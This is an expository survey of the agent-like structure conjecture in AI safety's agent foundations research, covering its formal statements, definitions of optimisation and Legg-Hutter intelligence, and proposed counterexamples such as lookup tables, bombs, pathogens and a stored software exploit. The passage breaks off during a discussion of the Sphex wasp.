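# The agent-like structure conjecture: formal statements and attempts at proof

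## What the conjecture claims and what would count as a proof

The agent-like structure conjecture, also called the agent structure problem, is the claim that a system that reliably achieves goals across many different environments probably contains a model of the world, a process that searches for plans, and a representation of the objective those plans serve. It belongs to agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical descriptions of goal-directed systems. The conjecture is still partly informal, and Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a short statement from a research group in the field, describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture".

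Two programs show why the claim is not obvious. Each steers a delivery robot through a building for one hour, receiving an observation from the robot's sensors every second and sending back a move. The first program keeps a floor plan in memory, corrects it when a door turns out to be locked, works out where various routes would lead, and sends the first move of the best route. The second program looks up each move in a very long list, which has a row for every possible sequence of observations from the start of the run to the present second. Its programmer could have filled in the list by running the first program on every possible sequence in advance. The two programs would then send identical moves in every situation the robot could meet within the hour, although only the first predicts or plans anything while the robot is moving.

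### Behaviour and structure

Both programs are policies. A policy is anything that maps past observations to actions, however it works inside. The environment takes in actions and returns observations, usually without revealing its full state. An environment class is the set of possible environments for testing the policy, such as all the buildings the robot might have to cross.

For a policy $p$, let $f_p(h)$ be the action that $p$ gives after a history of observations $h = (o_1, \dots, o_t)$. The behaviour of $p$ is the function $f_p$, so policies $p$ and $q$ have the same behaviour exactly when $f_p(h) = f_q(h)$ for every history $h$. The structure of $p$ is how it computes $f_p$. A lookup table is a policy that stores an action for every possible history and only looks up the one it needs.

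Dovetail's companion page *Behavior versus structure* explains that the distinction is familiar in mathematics and computing. A function is strictly a set of ordered pairs of inputs and outputs, so $x + x$ and $2x$ are the same function even if a machine takes different steps to evaluate them. Similarly, quicksort and bubble sort use different steps to return the same sorted list. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it. Some properties, such as running time and length in bits, belong to the algorithms, and the function has them only indirectly. For example, there may be a shortest running time among all its algorithms, but there is no longest.

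Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, considers what an outsider can learn about the structure of a black box that takes in strings and gives out strings. Any finite record of its inputs and outputs is compatible with a table that holds exactly that record, so testing alone never rules a table out, but testing combined with knowing the length of the program in the box can. A program that computes a function has a fixed length however many inputs the experimenter tries, while a table needs room for every tested pair. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs of a billion bits each, a table that writes everything out takes at least 200 billion bits. Compression lowers the figure, but the table still grows with the number of entries. Once the smallest table that could hold the record is longer than the program in the box, the box must contain something other than a table. The program might still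 compute a different function from the one the experimenter had in mind, and ruling out a table falls far short of showing that the program plans.

A commenter objected that computing a function is just a very good way of compressing its table, and asked why the difference should matter. Harwood conceded the point for programs that agree on every possible input. But a human or a language model faces far more possible inputs than it could store, so on some inputs a finite table must give different outputs from a program that computes the function, even if the two have agreed on every test so far. The commenter replied that which algorithm is running nearly always matters more than whether it is a table. That seems right, and it is why the conjecture has to be about a particular kind of algorithm. Dovetail is interested in the question for the same reason. Agent-like behaviour on some inputs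 need not carry over to others, but agent-like structure implies that it will.

The robot example refutes the simplest form of the conjecture, that good behaviour alone guarantees agent-like structure. If a run lasts finitely many steps and each step has finitely many possible observations, then every deterministic policy that performs well has a lookup table with the same behaviour. Any version worth proving therefore needs a further condition, and the successive statements of the conjecture differ mostly in which condition they add.

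### The statements from 2019 to 2024

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant acknowledged that neither term had a definition and suggested asking instead whether they could be defined so that the implication is true, useful and faithful to the original idea. Garrabrant mostly expected the answer to be no, but thought that a positive answer would be very useful and that the attempt might at least show what the terms ought to mean. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the implication true but uninformative.

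Garrabrant dealt with lookup tables by considering where they come from. Perhaps the only way to get a giant table that acts like an agent is to use an agent-like process to find it. The longer version of the 2019 question therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention. The robot's list satisfies this version because a planner filled it in. But the broader condition weakens the claim, since the theorem would hold even though an engineer who inspected the list would find no planner in it.

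Two years later, in *Selection Theorems*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) made the question part of a larger programme. He called for results about which kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection or the training of a machine-learning system, will produce in some broad class of environments. A selection theorem in this sense shows that whatever passes a given performance test must have a given property. His list of questions included whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like *internal* architecture. Adding "internal" leaves much less room for an appeal to causal history.

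In 2022 Thomas Kwa turned this into a prize problem, and *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) reproduces the text. Kwa's premise is that a system "steers far-away parts of the world" into a relatively small region of their possible states. The conclusion is that the system is very likely consequentialist, which for Kwa means that it has an internal world model and a search process. "Very likely" means that the probability approaches 1 as the system's size or optimisation power increases. Kwa noted that the conclusion is about structure.

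This version claims only that agent-like structure is very likely, so the existence of a lookup table does not refute it if such tables are rare among large systems that satisfy the premise. Wentworth expected arguments about compression to show that they are rare. A proof would also have to specify which distribution over systems the probability refers to, which the wording leaves open.

Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who stated the theorem precisely and proved it before Wentworth did. A disproof would also qualify if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement, and partial contributions would earn a proportional share. The prize was to fall to zero over about twelve months as Wentworth completed a series of posts on the subject, so under its terms, the offer expired in 2023. There appears to be no public record that Kwa paid any of it. Wentworth worked mostly on other problems.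 According to *The Plan*, a 2025 update on that research, work on natural latents, a mathematical tool for understanding abstraction, took up most of 2023 and 2024.

Wentworth's clarification of September 2022 needed a correction. Thane Ruthenis pointed out in a comment that a system could hold its target in place with simple heuristics if it had little exposure to the rest of the world. Ruthenis thought the premise should require something closer to a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature while a hostile civilisation tries to cool it, and proposed adding the word "robustly", so that the system *robustly* steers far-away parts of the world. Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, replied that robustness had always been part of the intended problem and that its absence from Kwa's wording had gone unnoticed. The edited post now includes the word.

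None of this produced a mathematical statement. Alex Altair, who led a small team on the problem at the research programme AI Safety Camp in 2024, judged that there was neither a theorem nor yet a conjecture, because a conjecture must be a statement with a truth value that someone could try to prove. Altair's own template names the objects such a statement would need but leaves most of them undefined. Altair also requires more than Kwa did, since agent-like structure in the template includes a representation of the agent's values as well as a world model and a planning module. Precise theorems now exist for parts of the claim. For example, Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that an agent with low average regret, meaning a small average shortfall from the best possible performance, must have a world model and belief-like memory.

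### Wentworth's tests for an answer

Wentworth wrote the 2022 post with future prize judges in mind, and expected many entrants to solve the wrong problem. His bluntest rule is that behavioural equivalence earns no credit. Coherence theorems, for example, show that a policy whose choices avoid certain kinds of waste acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The robot's lookup table can meet that description as well as the planner can, because the description constrains only $f_p$. The good regulator theorem, an older result about controllers and models of what they control, earns no credit for the same reason.

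A claim about a system's structure has to describe its parts. Wentworth defines a search process as a subsystem that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range of them, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The subsystem need not enumerate actions and check each one, which Wentworth regards as a common misreading of "search". It does have to be nearly isolated, meaning that the goal going in and the plan coming out carry all the statistical dependence between the subsystem and everything else. In technical terms, the goal and plan form a Markov blanket around it. The definition still holds if a cosmic ray flips a bit inside the blanket, as long as this brings in almost no information.

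The world model should be another such subsystem that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth leaves the form of those queries as "a wide-open question", so anyone who attempts a proof has to complete the definition first. Even so, the sketch is enough to distinguish the two robot programs, because nothing in the list takes in a goal and returns a plan.

Wentworth also requires the mathematical framework to be able to represent the everyday world. This excludes Markov decision processes in which the policy sees the whole state of the environment, since a robot cannot see through a closed door. It also excludes state machines with fewer than exponentially many states. In an office block, 300 light switches have $2^{300}$ joint settings, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many for a theory that has to handle states one by one. The framework must also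 represent neural networks and living organisms without an exponential blow-up, but it need not cover quantum mechanics. By this standard, a theorem about small or fully visible environments can be at most a step towards an answer.

The most contentious rule makes the conjecture harder to disprove than to prove. A proof may use any single framework that plausibly applies to the real world, while a disproof must rule out all of them. Wentworth had in mind disproofs that model agents and environments as arbitrary programs, then use Rice's theorem (roughly, that no algorithm can decide interesting questions about what arbitrary programs do) to declare the conjecture false. But real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. The same method can "prove" that learning is impossible, because a sufficiently general class of functions takes exponentially many data points to learn. A serious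 disproof would have to hold in environments with realistic regularities, such as a finite speed of information and physical laws that are the same everywhere and at all times.

Behind the rule is a point of logic. Kwa's wording is a template that many precise statements could fill. If $T(F)$ is the version of the claim in framework $F$, then the conjecture amounts to

$$\exists F \; [\, F \text{ is plausible and } T(F) \text{ is true} \,].$$

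One suitable $F$ proves it. Its negation is that $T(F)$ is false for every plausible $F$, and a single failure does not establish that.

### Whether the asymmetry is fair

The logic is sound under that reading of the conjecture, but nobody has said exactly which frameworks count as plausible. Alex Flint, commenting on the post, asked whether one system that steers the far-away world without a world model or planning would be enough to disprove the conjecture. Wentworth answered that it could be in principle, but that a counterexample might well reveal a gap in the problem description instead, and that a disproof should show that nothing "basically like the claim" is true. Some repairs to the description are legitimate, such as adding the word "robustly", which Wentworth had meant from the start. But repeated often enough, such repairs would protect the conjecture from any evidence and lead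 to the empty definition that Garrabrant warned about. Wentworth accepts that deciding when an extra condition has become too restrictive is subjective, and asks only that judges explain their decisions.

The low bar for proofs also has a drawback. If the claim holds in one plausible framework and fails in another, the conjecture is true under Wentworth's rule. But an engineer who wants to know whether a particular trained network contains a planner can't rely on either result until someone shows that its assumptions hold for that network. The asymmetry between proof and disproof is therefore reasonable for awarding a prize, where the question is whether a true theorem of this kind exists, but it is a poor guide to what to believe about a given AI system.

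The standard for disproofs can also be met. Wentworth's model for a disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved for one formal system but which extends to any other that is expressive enough, because the argument relies on so few of the system's features. The lookup table is a similarly general counterexample to the bluntest form of the conjecture, since it exists in any framework with finite runs, finitely many observations and no limit on size. Against a version that does limit size, an equally general disproof would need a compact policy that performs robustly in realistic environments and has no separable world model or search process. It would also need a reason to think that such policies are not rare, since the conjecture is only about what is very likely.

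## Ways to define robust goal achievement

Whether a compact policy can perform robustly without a world model or a search process depends on what "perform robustly" means. Researchers have proposed several definitions, some of which select different policies. Each has to leave out structure to avoid the empty definition that Garrabrant warned about. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), for example, defines intelligence by its effects, and allows that capacities other than reasoning and planning, including some that humans lack, could have the same effects.

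### Steering at a distance

Wentworth's premise, that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their state space, requires a notion of distance. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* models the world as a large graphical model, a network of variables with arrows for direct influence, and treats some of the variables as the system. Something is far away if many nested Markov blankets separate it from the system. For example, the state of the whole building at each second between the delivery robot's current move and the end of the hour is a Markov blanket, because the move can affect the end of the hour only through those intermediate states.

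Without the distance condition, one could call a rock a perfect optimiser of its own behaviour by treating whatever it does as its goal. The condition excludes the rock because it has almost no effect on the rest of the room.

To say how small the final set of states is, one can compare two probability distributions over a distant variable $X$: $P$ with the system at work and $Q$ without it. The difference in bits is

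$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

If a parcel would otherwise be equally likely to end the hour in any of 16 rooms, and the robot always leaves it in one particular room, the robot has contributed 4 bits. If the rest of the world follows the same laws in both cases, this number can never grow from one blanket to the next, so the robot's outputs must also differ from the reference by at least 4 bits. When $Q$ is uniform, $D$ measures how much the system has narrowed the outcomes, but with any other $Q$ a system can score highly by shifting the results toward outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$, without narrowing them at all.

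Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects this picture to expected utility maximisation, which is equivalent to reducing the number of bits needed to describe a system's state in a fixed code. If the world has finitely many states and $u$ is a utility function, we can use a code in which state $x$ takes $\log_2 Z - u(x)$ bits, where $Z = \sum_x 2^{u(x)}$. The average description is then shortest exactly when the average utility is highest.

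The premise leaves unclear whether steering requires the same outcome in all circumstances. For example, a robot might drop its parcel in the nearest cupboard, whatever building it is in. The outcome is then narrow within each building but different in every one. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broad set of starting points, despite perturbations along the way. This keeps the target fixed while the circumstances vary, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by achieving a goal.

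### Moving up an ordering

In Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), optimisation occurs when, over time, a system's state moves up an ordering of states. The ordering must rank any two states, though it may rank them equally, and it need not reflect anyone's preferences. The definition requires neither distance nor a small target. A probe that rolls to the bottom of a crater moves up an ordering in which lower is better, and a rocket that carries samples back to Earth moves up one that puts states with the samples safely home above all others.

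Altair measures how far up a state is by adding a probability distribution $P$, which represents what an observer expected beforehand. The "absolute optimization" of a state $x$ is

$$\Omega(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} P(y),$$

where the sum runs over all states that rank at least as high as $x$. Each extra bit halves the probability that remains. Take three fair coins and an ordering in which more heads are better. Three heads score 3 bits, because only one outcome in eight does as well. Two heads score 1 bit, one head about 0.19 bits and no heads 0. The optimisation between two moments is the difference between the scores.

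This describes one system in one environment. Dovetail's page *Agent* adds robustness by requiring that an agent would move the state strongly up the ordering if placed in any of a wide variety of environments. An action that helps in one environment may do harm in another, in which case no fixed sequence of actions will meet this requirement.

An ordering of states is often too weak to compare policies. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (Mateusz Bagiński, 2024) gives an example in which one policy reaches the best or third-best state with probability 0.5 each, while another reaches the second-best with probability 0.99 and the fourth-best with probability 0.01. If the four states have values of 10, 9, 2 and 1, the second policy has the higher expected value, 8.92 to 6. If the values are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the first policy does, 6 to 2.98, even though the ordering is the same.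 Bagiński also points out that someone has to choose when to evaluate the outcome. A robot that delivers a parcel after twenty minutes and knocks it downstairs after forty does well if evaluated at thirty minutes and badly if evaluated at fifty.

Using $\Omega$ itself as the value of a state gives numbers, but Bagiński notes that the problem then becomes maximising expected reward. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* says that comparing the strength of two trajectories typically requires structure beyond an ordering, such as a probability measure or a utility function. The ordering is still useful for defining optimisation in general, but a theorem about policies that succeed with some probability will probably need more structure.

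### Averages and worst cases

Once outcomes have numerical values, the remaining problem is how to combine results from different environments. Let $V_\mu^\pi$ be the expected utility that policy $\pi$ obtains in environment $\mu$, and let $V_\mu^*$ be the highest value that any policy could obtain there. For an environment class $M$ with weights $w_\mu$ that add up to 1, the average score and the worst-case regret are

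$$\text{Avg}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in M} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi, \qquad \text{Reg}(\pi) = \sup_{\mu \in M} \left( V_\mu^* - V_\mu^\pi \right).$$

A high average and low regret are both good. Suppose policies A and B deliver parcels in three buildings with equal weights, and a perfect policy would always succeed.

| | Building 1 | Building 2 | Building 3 | Average | Worst result | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
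| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Policy B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A ranks first on the average, and B ranks first on both worst-case measures. A selection theorem for policies with an average above 0.62 would apply only to A, and one for policies with regret below 0.5 would apply only to B. If A had a world model and B did not, the first theorem could be true and the second false.

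Unlike the worst result, a policy's worst-case regret does not get worse when we add an environment in which no policy can do well and the policy does as well as possible. If we add a fourth building with so many locked doors that no policy can deliver more than 5 per cent of its parcels, and A and B both reach that limit, their worst results both become 0.05 but their worst-case regrets do not change.

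The average in this example is sensitive to the weights. If building 3 has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest, A's average is $0.9 - 0.8w$, so B overtakes A once $w$ exceeds 0.375. Ortega (2015) describes a general class of decision problems that has expectation and worst case as limits. One measure between these limits is $\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_\mu w_\mu e^{\beta V_\mu^\pi}$, which approaches the average as $\beta$ goes to 0 and the worst result as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity. With equal weights and $\beta = -1$, A scores about 0.56, which is already below B's score.

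Legg and Hutter argue for averaging performance across environments. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Answering "yes" wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. A sensible player will have learned to say "yes" by then and will die, while one who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive. Success in one environment can therefore be luck, and a measure that looks only at the worst environment may penalise sensible learning. But people who rely on a system in a particular building don't benefit from its good results elsewhere.

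### Legg-Hutter intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* applies the average to an enormous environment class. Its informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the formal version, the environment sends a reward along with each observation, and the policy's task is to collect as much reward as possible. The class $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The score is

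$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal Turing machine. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's gets about a millionth of the weight.

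Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. A complex environment can still be trivially easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the policy does. The measure gives a low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it excels at one fairly complex task and can do nothing in most other environments.

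$\Upsilon$ is as general as the conjecture's premise requires, but nobody can compute it exactly, because $K$ is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

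A high score does not rule out lookup tables either. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of $\Upsilon$ that discounts later rewards, and shows that a policy can come arbitrarily close to the top score by memorising what the best policy would do for the first $k$ steps. If each reward counts for 95 per cent of the one before, 90 steps are enough to come within 0.01 of the top score. Even with only two possible inputs at each step, the table would have about $10^{27}$ rows, but the definition of $\Upsilon$ does not limit a policy's size.

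### The objection from the choice of machine

The main objection to $\Upsilon$ is that it depends on the choice of universal machine. $K$ appears in an exponent, so a change of 10 bits can multiply an environment's weight by about a thousand. Legg and Hutter argued in 2007 that the choice hardly matters, because switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But even one bit can change which agent scores higher. In the example with three buildings, suppose the buildings have equally long programs on one machine, but the program for building 3 is one bit shorter on another. On the second machine, building 3 has half the total weight, and A's average drops to 0.5, below B's.

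Leike and Hutter show how strongly the score can depend on the choice of machine, using AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under the same kind of simplicity weighting. AIXI has the highest possible $\Upsilon$ when the score uses the same machine as AIXI. But an environment can give no reward forever after AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other first action. If the score uses a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 while some other policies score close to 1.

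Their construction can also make any computable policy, even one that does nothing, score within any chosen margin of the maximum. It does this by giving enough weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Excluding such machines as unnatural requires a definition of "natural", and Leike and Hutter report that a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to find one failed. Another proposal is to allow only machines that can simulate a trusted reference machine with a short program, and that the reference machine can also simulate with a short program. This still requires choosing a reference machine, and it may not exclude much. With a margin of 0.01, the machine that rewards conformity to a chosen policy needs only about seven extra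 bits to run the reference machine's programs. The length of the program the reference machine needs to simulate that machine depends mainly on how complex the reference machine and the policy are, and a policy of doing nothing is very simple.

Another reply is that AIXI explores too little. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts acting with pure prediction, where changing the universal Turing machine adds only a constant number of errors if the sequence is deterministic and computable. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent that expects an action to be harmful may never try it and so never learn that it was safe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends adding exploration, for instance by Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a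 while as if it were the real one.

Exploration improves the agent, but its score still depends on the choice of universal machine. Exploration does suggest a definition without weights, under which a policy passes if its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter cite a policy called BayesExp that passes whichever universal machine is used. They doubt that this is a good standard, though, because a policy can meet it by falling into a trap, where the best achievable value is also low, and because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous.

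The other ways of avoiding weights also fail for a class this broad. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is better than any other in the sense of doing at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one, because for any two policies, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. Worst-case regret can't rank deterministic policies either, because they all have the maximum regret of 1. Whatever first action such a policy takes, some environment punishes that action forever and rewards all the others.

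The objection therefore rules out $\Upsilon$ as a neutral, universal standard, but it is much weaker against weighted averages in general. Someone who tests a robot in 200 real buildings can state how often each one will come up and use those frequencies as weights. A theorem for that class and those weights is meaningful, though it applies only to them.

### Whether the definition supplies the goal

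Altair's definition takes an ordering as an input, and average performance and worst-case regret each take a utility function. $\Upsilon$ also assumes a goal, which the environment supplies through its rewards. Wentworth's premise and Flint's definition are meant to detect a goal, so they require only that some small target exists. A robot that reliably hides every parcel in the cellar fails a test of delivery, but it may steer parcels as precisely as a robot that delivers them. Wentworth's formal version is closer to the definitions that assume a goal, since fixing a code amounts to fixing a utility function.

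Detecting optimisation is difficult because, whatever state a system ends in, someone can put that state at the top of an ordering and call the system a strong optimiser. Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) answers with an analogy. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, and the same chance of producing any other sequence of twenty tosses. But after seeing twenty heads, even an observer who initially gave only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the coin always lands heads should favour that explanation by about 100 to 1. An irregular sequence doesn't give similar support to the explanation that the coin had to produce exactly that sequence, because that explanation was far less probable to begin with.

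Altair likewise considers targets with short descriptions more plausible. For example, a parcel's target is more plausibly "on the addressee's desk" than a precise tilt against the third radiator. Description length again depends on the choice of universal machine, as Altair acknowledges in a comment, so detection has some of the same problems as $\Upsilon$. Altair also mentions testing whether the system reaches the same target in other environments, and whether a criterion for the target is written somewhere inside the system. Using the second test in the conjecture's premise would be circular.

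### New environments and new goals

"Achieving goals across many environments" combines two abilities, coping with new environments and coping with new goals. A robot has the first if it still delivers to the mail room after a move to an unfamiliar building. Here the utility function is fixed and the environment $\mu$ varies. The robot has the second if it can go wherever someone sends it within one building. Here $\mu$ is fixed and the policy receives a goal $g$ as an extra input, which makes it a goal-conditioned policy.

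A system may be able to achieve one goal in many environments but not many goals in one environment, or the reverse. In any floor plan without loops, a robot that keeps to the left-hand wall eventually finds the exit, so one short rule works in infinitely many buildings. But the rule doesn't work if the robot must also stay out of the server room. A robot in a building with 50 rooms could instead store the next door to take for each of the 2,450 pairs of current room and destination. It could then reach any room on request, but the stored doors would not help it in a building with a different layout.

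A theorem about one ability therefore need not extend to the other. A policy that serves many goals in one building can have all the information it needs about the building fixed in advance, and its responses to different destinations reveal a lot about which rooms adjoin which. They reveal even more if the goals are composite, such as visiting several rooms in a set order. Some policies with one goal in many buildings, such as the wall-following robot, never have to work out where they are. Others may have to do so as they move, but only as far as the answer affects their next move.

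*Universal Intelligence* blurs the distinction between goals and environments. The environment determines the rewards, so a new goal is formally a new environment, and the policy has to discover the goal from the rewards. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because stating a goal directly would require the agent to understand language. One can turn a goal-conditioned task into such an environment by showing the goal as an observation and rewarding its achievement. The reverse does not work in general, because environments can also differ in ways that changing the goal cannot reproduce, such as whether a door is locked or where a wall stands.

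## Proposed counterexamples and the conditions they suggest

After *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* appeared in 2022, commenters proposed examples of things that steer distant parts of the world without seeming to plan. Shmi suggested black holes. Alex Flint added a nuclear bomb, a pathogen, a computer with a stored exploit and natural selection, and called them "naive things that don't really rule the conjecture out". Wentworth expected that some supposed counterexamples would work only under very specific conditions, and that one could exclude them by arguing that such conditions rarely arise by themselves in a large system.

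Excluding a proposed counterexample requires adding a condition to the conjecture's premise. A condition is principled if there is a reason to accept it apart from the case it removes, such as that it follows from what achieving a goal means or that every physical system is subject to it. The condition also must not mention models or planning, since the conjecture would then assume its conclusion.

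### The lookup table

The classic lookup table example comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every typable string of sentences in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine finds the strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

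A lookup table meets the conjecture's premise as long as the test stays within the cases its programmers foresaw, but it meets neither part of the conclusion because nothing in it predicts or plans. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) suggests excluding such tables either by limiting the policy's description length or by requiring robustness in a larger environment class, where a given table may lack the rows it needs.

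Block had considered an objection much like the second. If the programmers recorded their strings last year, the machine has no good answer to a question about the latest events in the Middle East. Block replied that a person can be intelligent and know nothing of current events, and that the programmers could simulate Robinson Crusoe. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it isn't intelligent.

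A larger environment class does not rule out every lookup table. Each finite table fails in some class, but if a theorem fixes the class first, a larger table can still succeed unless the theorem also bounds the policy's size. Altair mentions the alternative of letting the class grow as part of the limit that the theorem describes. Bounding the policy's size is more straightforward, and it is principled because no physical system has unlimited storage.

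### Black holes and bombs

A black hole can draw matter from a wide region of space into a small one. Shmi argued that a black hole cannot contain a world model or a search process because it is nearly all vacuum. Whether it meets the conjecture's premise depends on how one counts states. The final region is small, but a black hole has the largest entropy possible for its size, so a huge number of microscopic states fit the outcome.

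The bomb raises the same difficulty. Flint acknowledged that it leaves its surroundings in a high-entropy configuration, which may not be a small part of the state space. Eigil Rischel replied that "high entropy" basically means being a large part of the state space. By that measure, the bomb fails the premise, so no extra condition is needed to exclude it. But the bomb meets the premise under a coarser description. If each of a city's 1,000 buildings can be either standing or collapsed, there are $2^{1000}$ combinations, and a large enough bomb reliably produces only one of them.

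Adam Jermyn attributed the bomb's success to brute force, since almost nothing can withstand that much energy, and suggested requiring that the actions be specific to the starting situation. This would rule out a bomb that does the same thing everywhere, but not a demolition crew that studies each building. Measuring steering in bits cannot distinguish the two because it compares only the outcomes. *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, argues more broadly that the usual picture of an agent treats its inputs and outputs as information and leaves out energy.

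Jermyn's condition requires the environment class to be varied enough that no fixed sequence of actions succeeds throughout. The condition is principled, and one can state it without looking inside the system. It also excludes the black hole, whose pull does not depend on what it would take to draw in a particular object. But it is weak, because a system can respond to circumstances without predicting anything. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes such a system, a thermostat made of two metal strips that bend with the temperature and trip a switch. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep running the heater however hot the house becomes.

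### The pathogen

Flint's pathogen spreads through a large population and steers everyone towards a single configuration, coughing. The target is narrow and most victims are far from the first infection, so the case meets those parts of the premise better than the bomb does. The virus has no world model and makes no plans, although Flint noted that someone might say a consequentialist must have built it.

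Jermyn answered that the pathogen isn't robust, because people acquire immunity and invent vaccines. If a pathogen evolves to evade those defences, it is no longer a fixed virus, and natural selection is the system doing the steering.

Thane Ruthenis based a stronger condition on this kind of opposition, requiring that the system be able to steer against powerful counteracting influences, including ones it has never met. Ruthenis argued that controlling a distant point requires controlling the causal path to it and compensating for everything else that affects it. Both require predicting the world's effects, and Ruthenis would call any internal process that made this possible a world model "by definition". To handle new kinds of attack, the system would then need a general method of extracting solutions from the model.

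The condition is reasonable, since a system that fails at the first resistance hardly achieves its goal robustly. The argument from it is less secure. If a world model is defined as whatever makes the compensation possible, the conclusion is much weaker than Wentworth's, which requires a separate part with limited connections to the rest. No known animal or person could hold a room at a steady temperature against a hostile civilisation, so a theorem that required this might apply to nothing that exists. A usable premise would have to specify what the opponent can do, for instance that it may lock any three doors while the delivery robot is on its way. But if the opponent has so few moves, a fixed set of rules might again be enough.

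### The stored exploit

Suppose Flint discovers a powerful flaw in the Linux kernel that nobody else knows about. Flint writes a program to exploit it and sets a computer to wait 24 hours, then take over many machines across the internet. To an outside observer, the computer seems to be carrying out the takeover, although it has no world model or planning routine. The example meets the premise's requirements of distance and a narrow outcome. Jermyn again questioned robustness, because the takeover works only until someone patches the flaw, whereas an agent that could model and plan might discover others.

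Rischel tried to exclude the case as improbable. The vast majority of a computer's possible initial states contain neither an unknown exploit nor a script to deploy it. Rischel said a state with both becomes likely only if we include the programmer, who does have a world model.

Flint asked why the same reasoning should not apply to the programmer. The vast majority of initial states for a lump of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms do not include a person programming a computer to take over the internet. A single exploit is also much simpler than a human, so if things formed at random out of nothing, a computer with an exploit would be more likely to appear than a competent human who intended to take over the internet. Rischel did not reply.

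Flint has the better of this exchange. Let $S$ mean that a system succeeds in the takeover and $A$ that it has agent-like structure. The conjecture concerns

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } S)}{P(A \text{ and } S) + P(\text{not } A \text{ and } S)}.$$

Rischel observes that the second term in the denominator is tiny, and Flint that the first may be far smaller. Suppose that coin tosses choose every bit of a program, that the exploit and its script take 100,000 bits, and that the shortest planner that does the same job takes 10 million. The script is then more probable by a factor of $2^{9{,}900{,}000}$. Counting computers as people actually set them up would not help, because although nearly every stored exploit would then come from a programmer, there would still be no planner in the computer.

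Requiring robustness works better here than requiring improbability. If defenders patch each flaw after its first use, the script needs another stored exploit for every patch. At 100,000 bits per exploit, the list becomes longer than the planner after 100 patches. Random bits would then be more likely to produce the planner than the script, provided the planner can find new flaws fast enough. This condition is principled for the same reason as Ruthenis's.

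### The Sphex wasp

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside briefly, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that one wasp did this forty times. In the usual telling, the wasp reliably provides for her young by following a chain of triggers, without a model or a plan.

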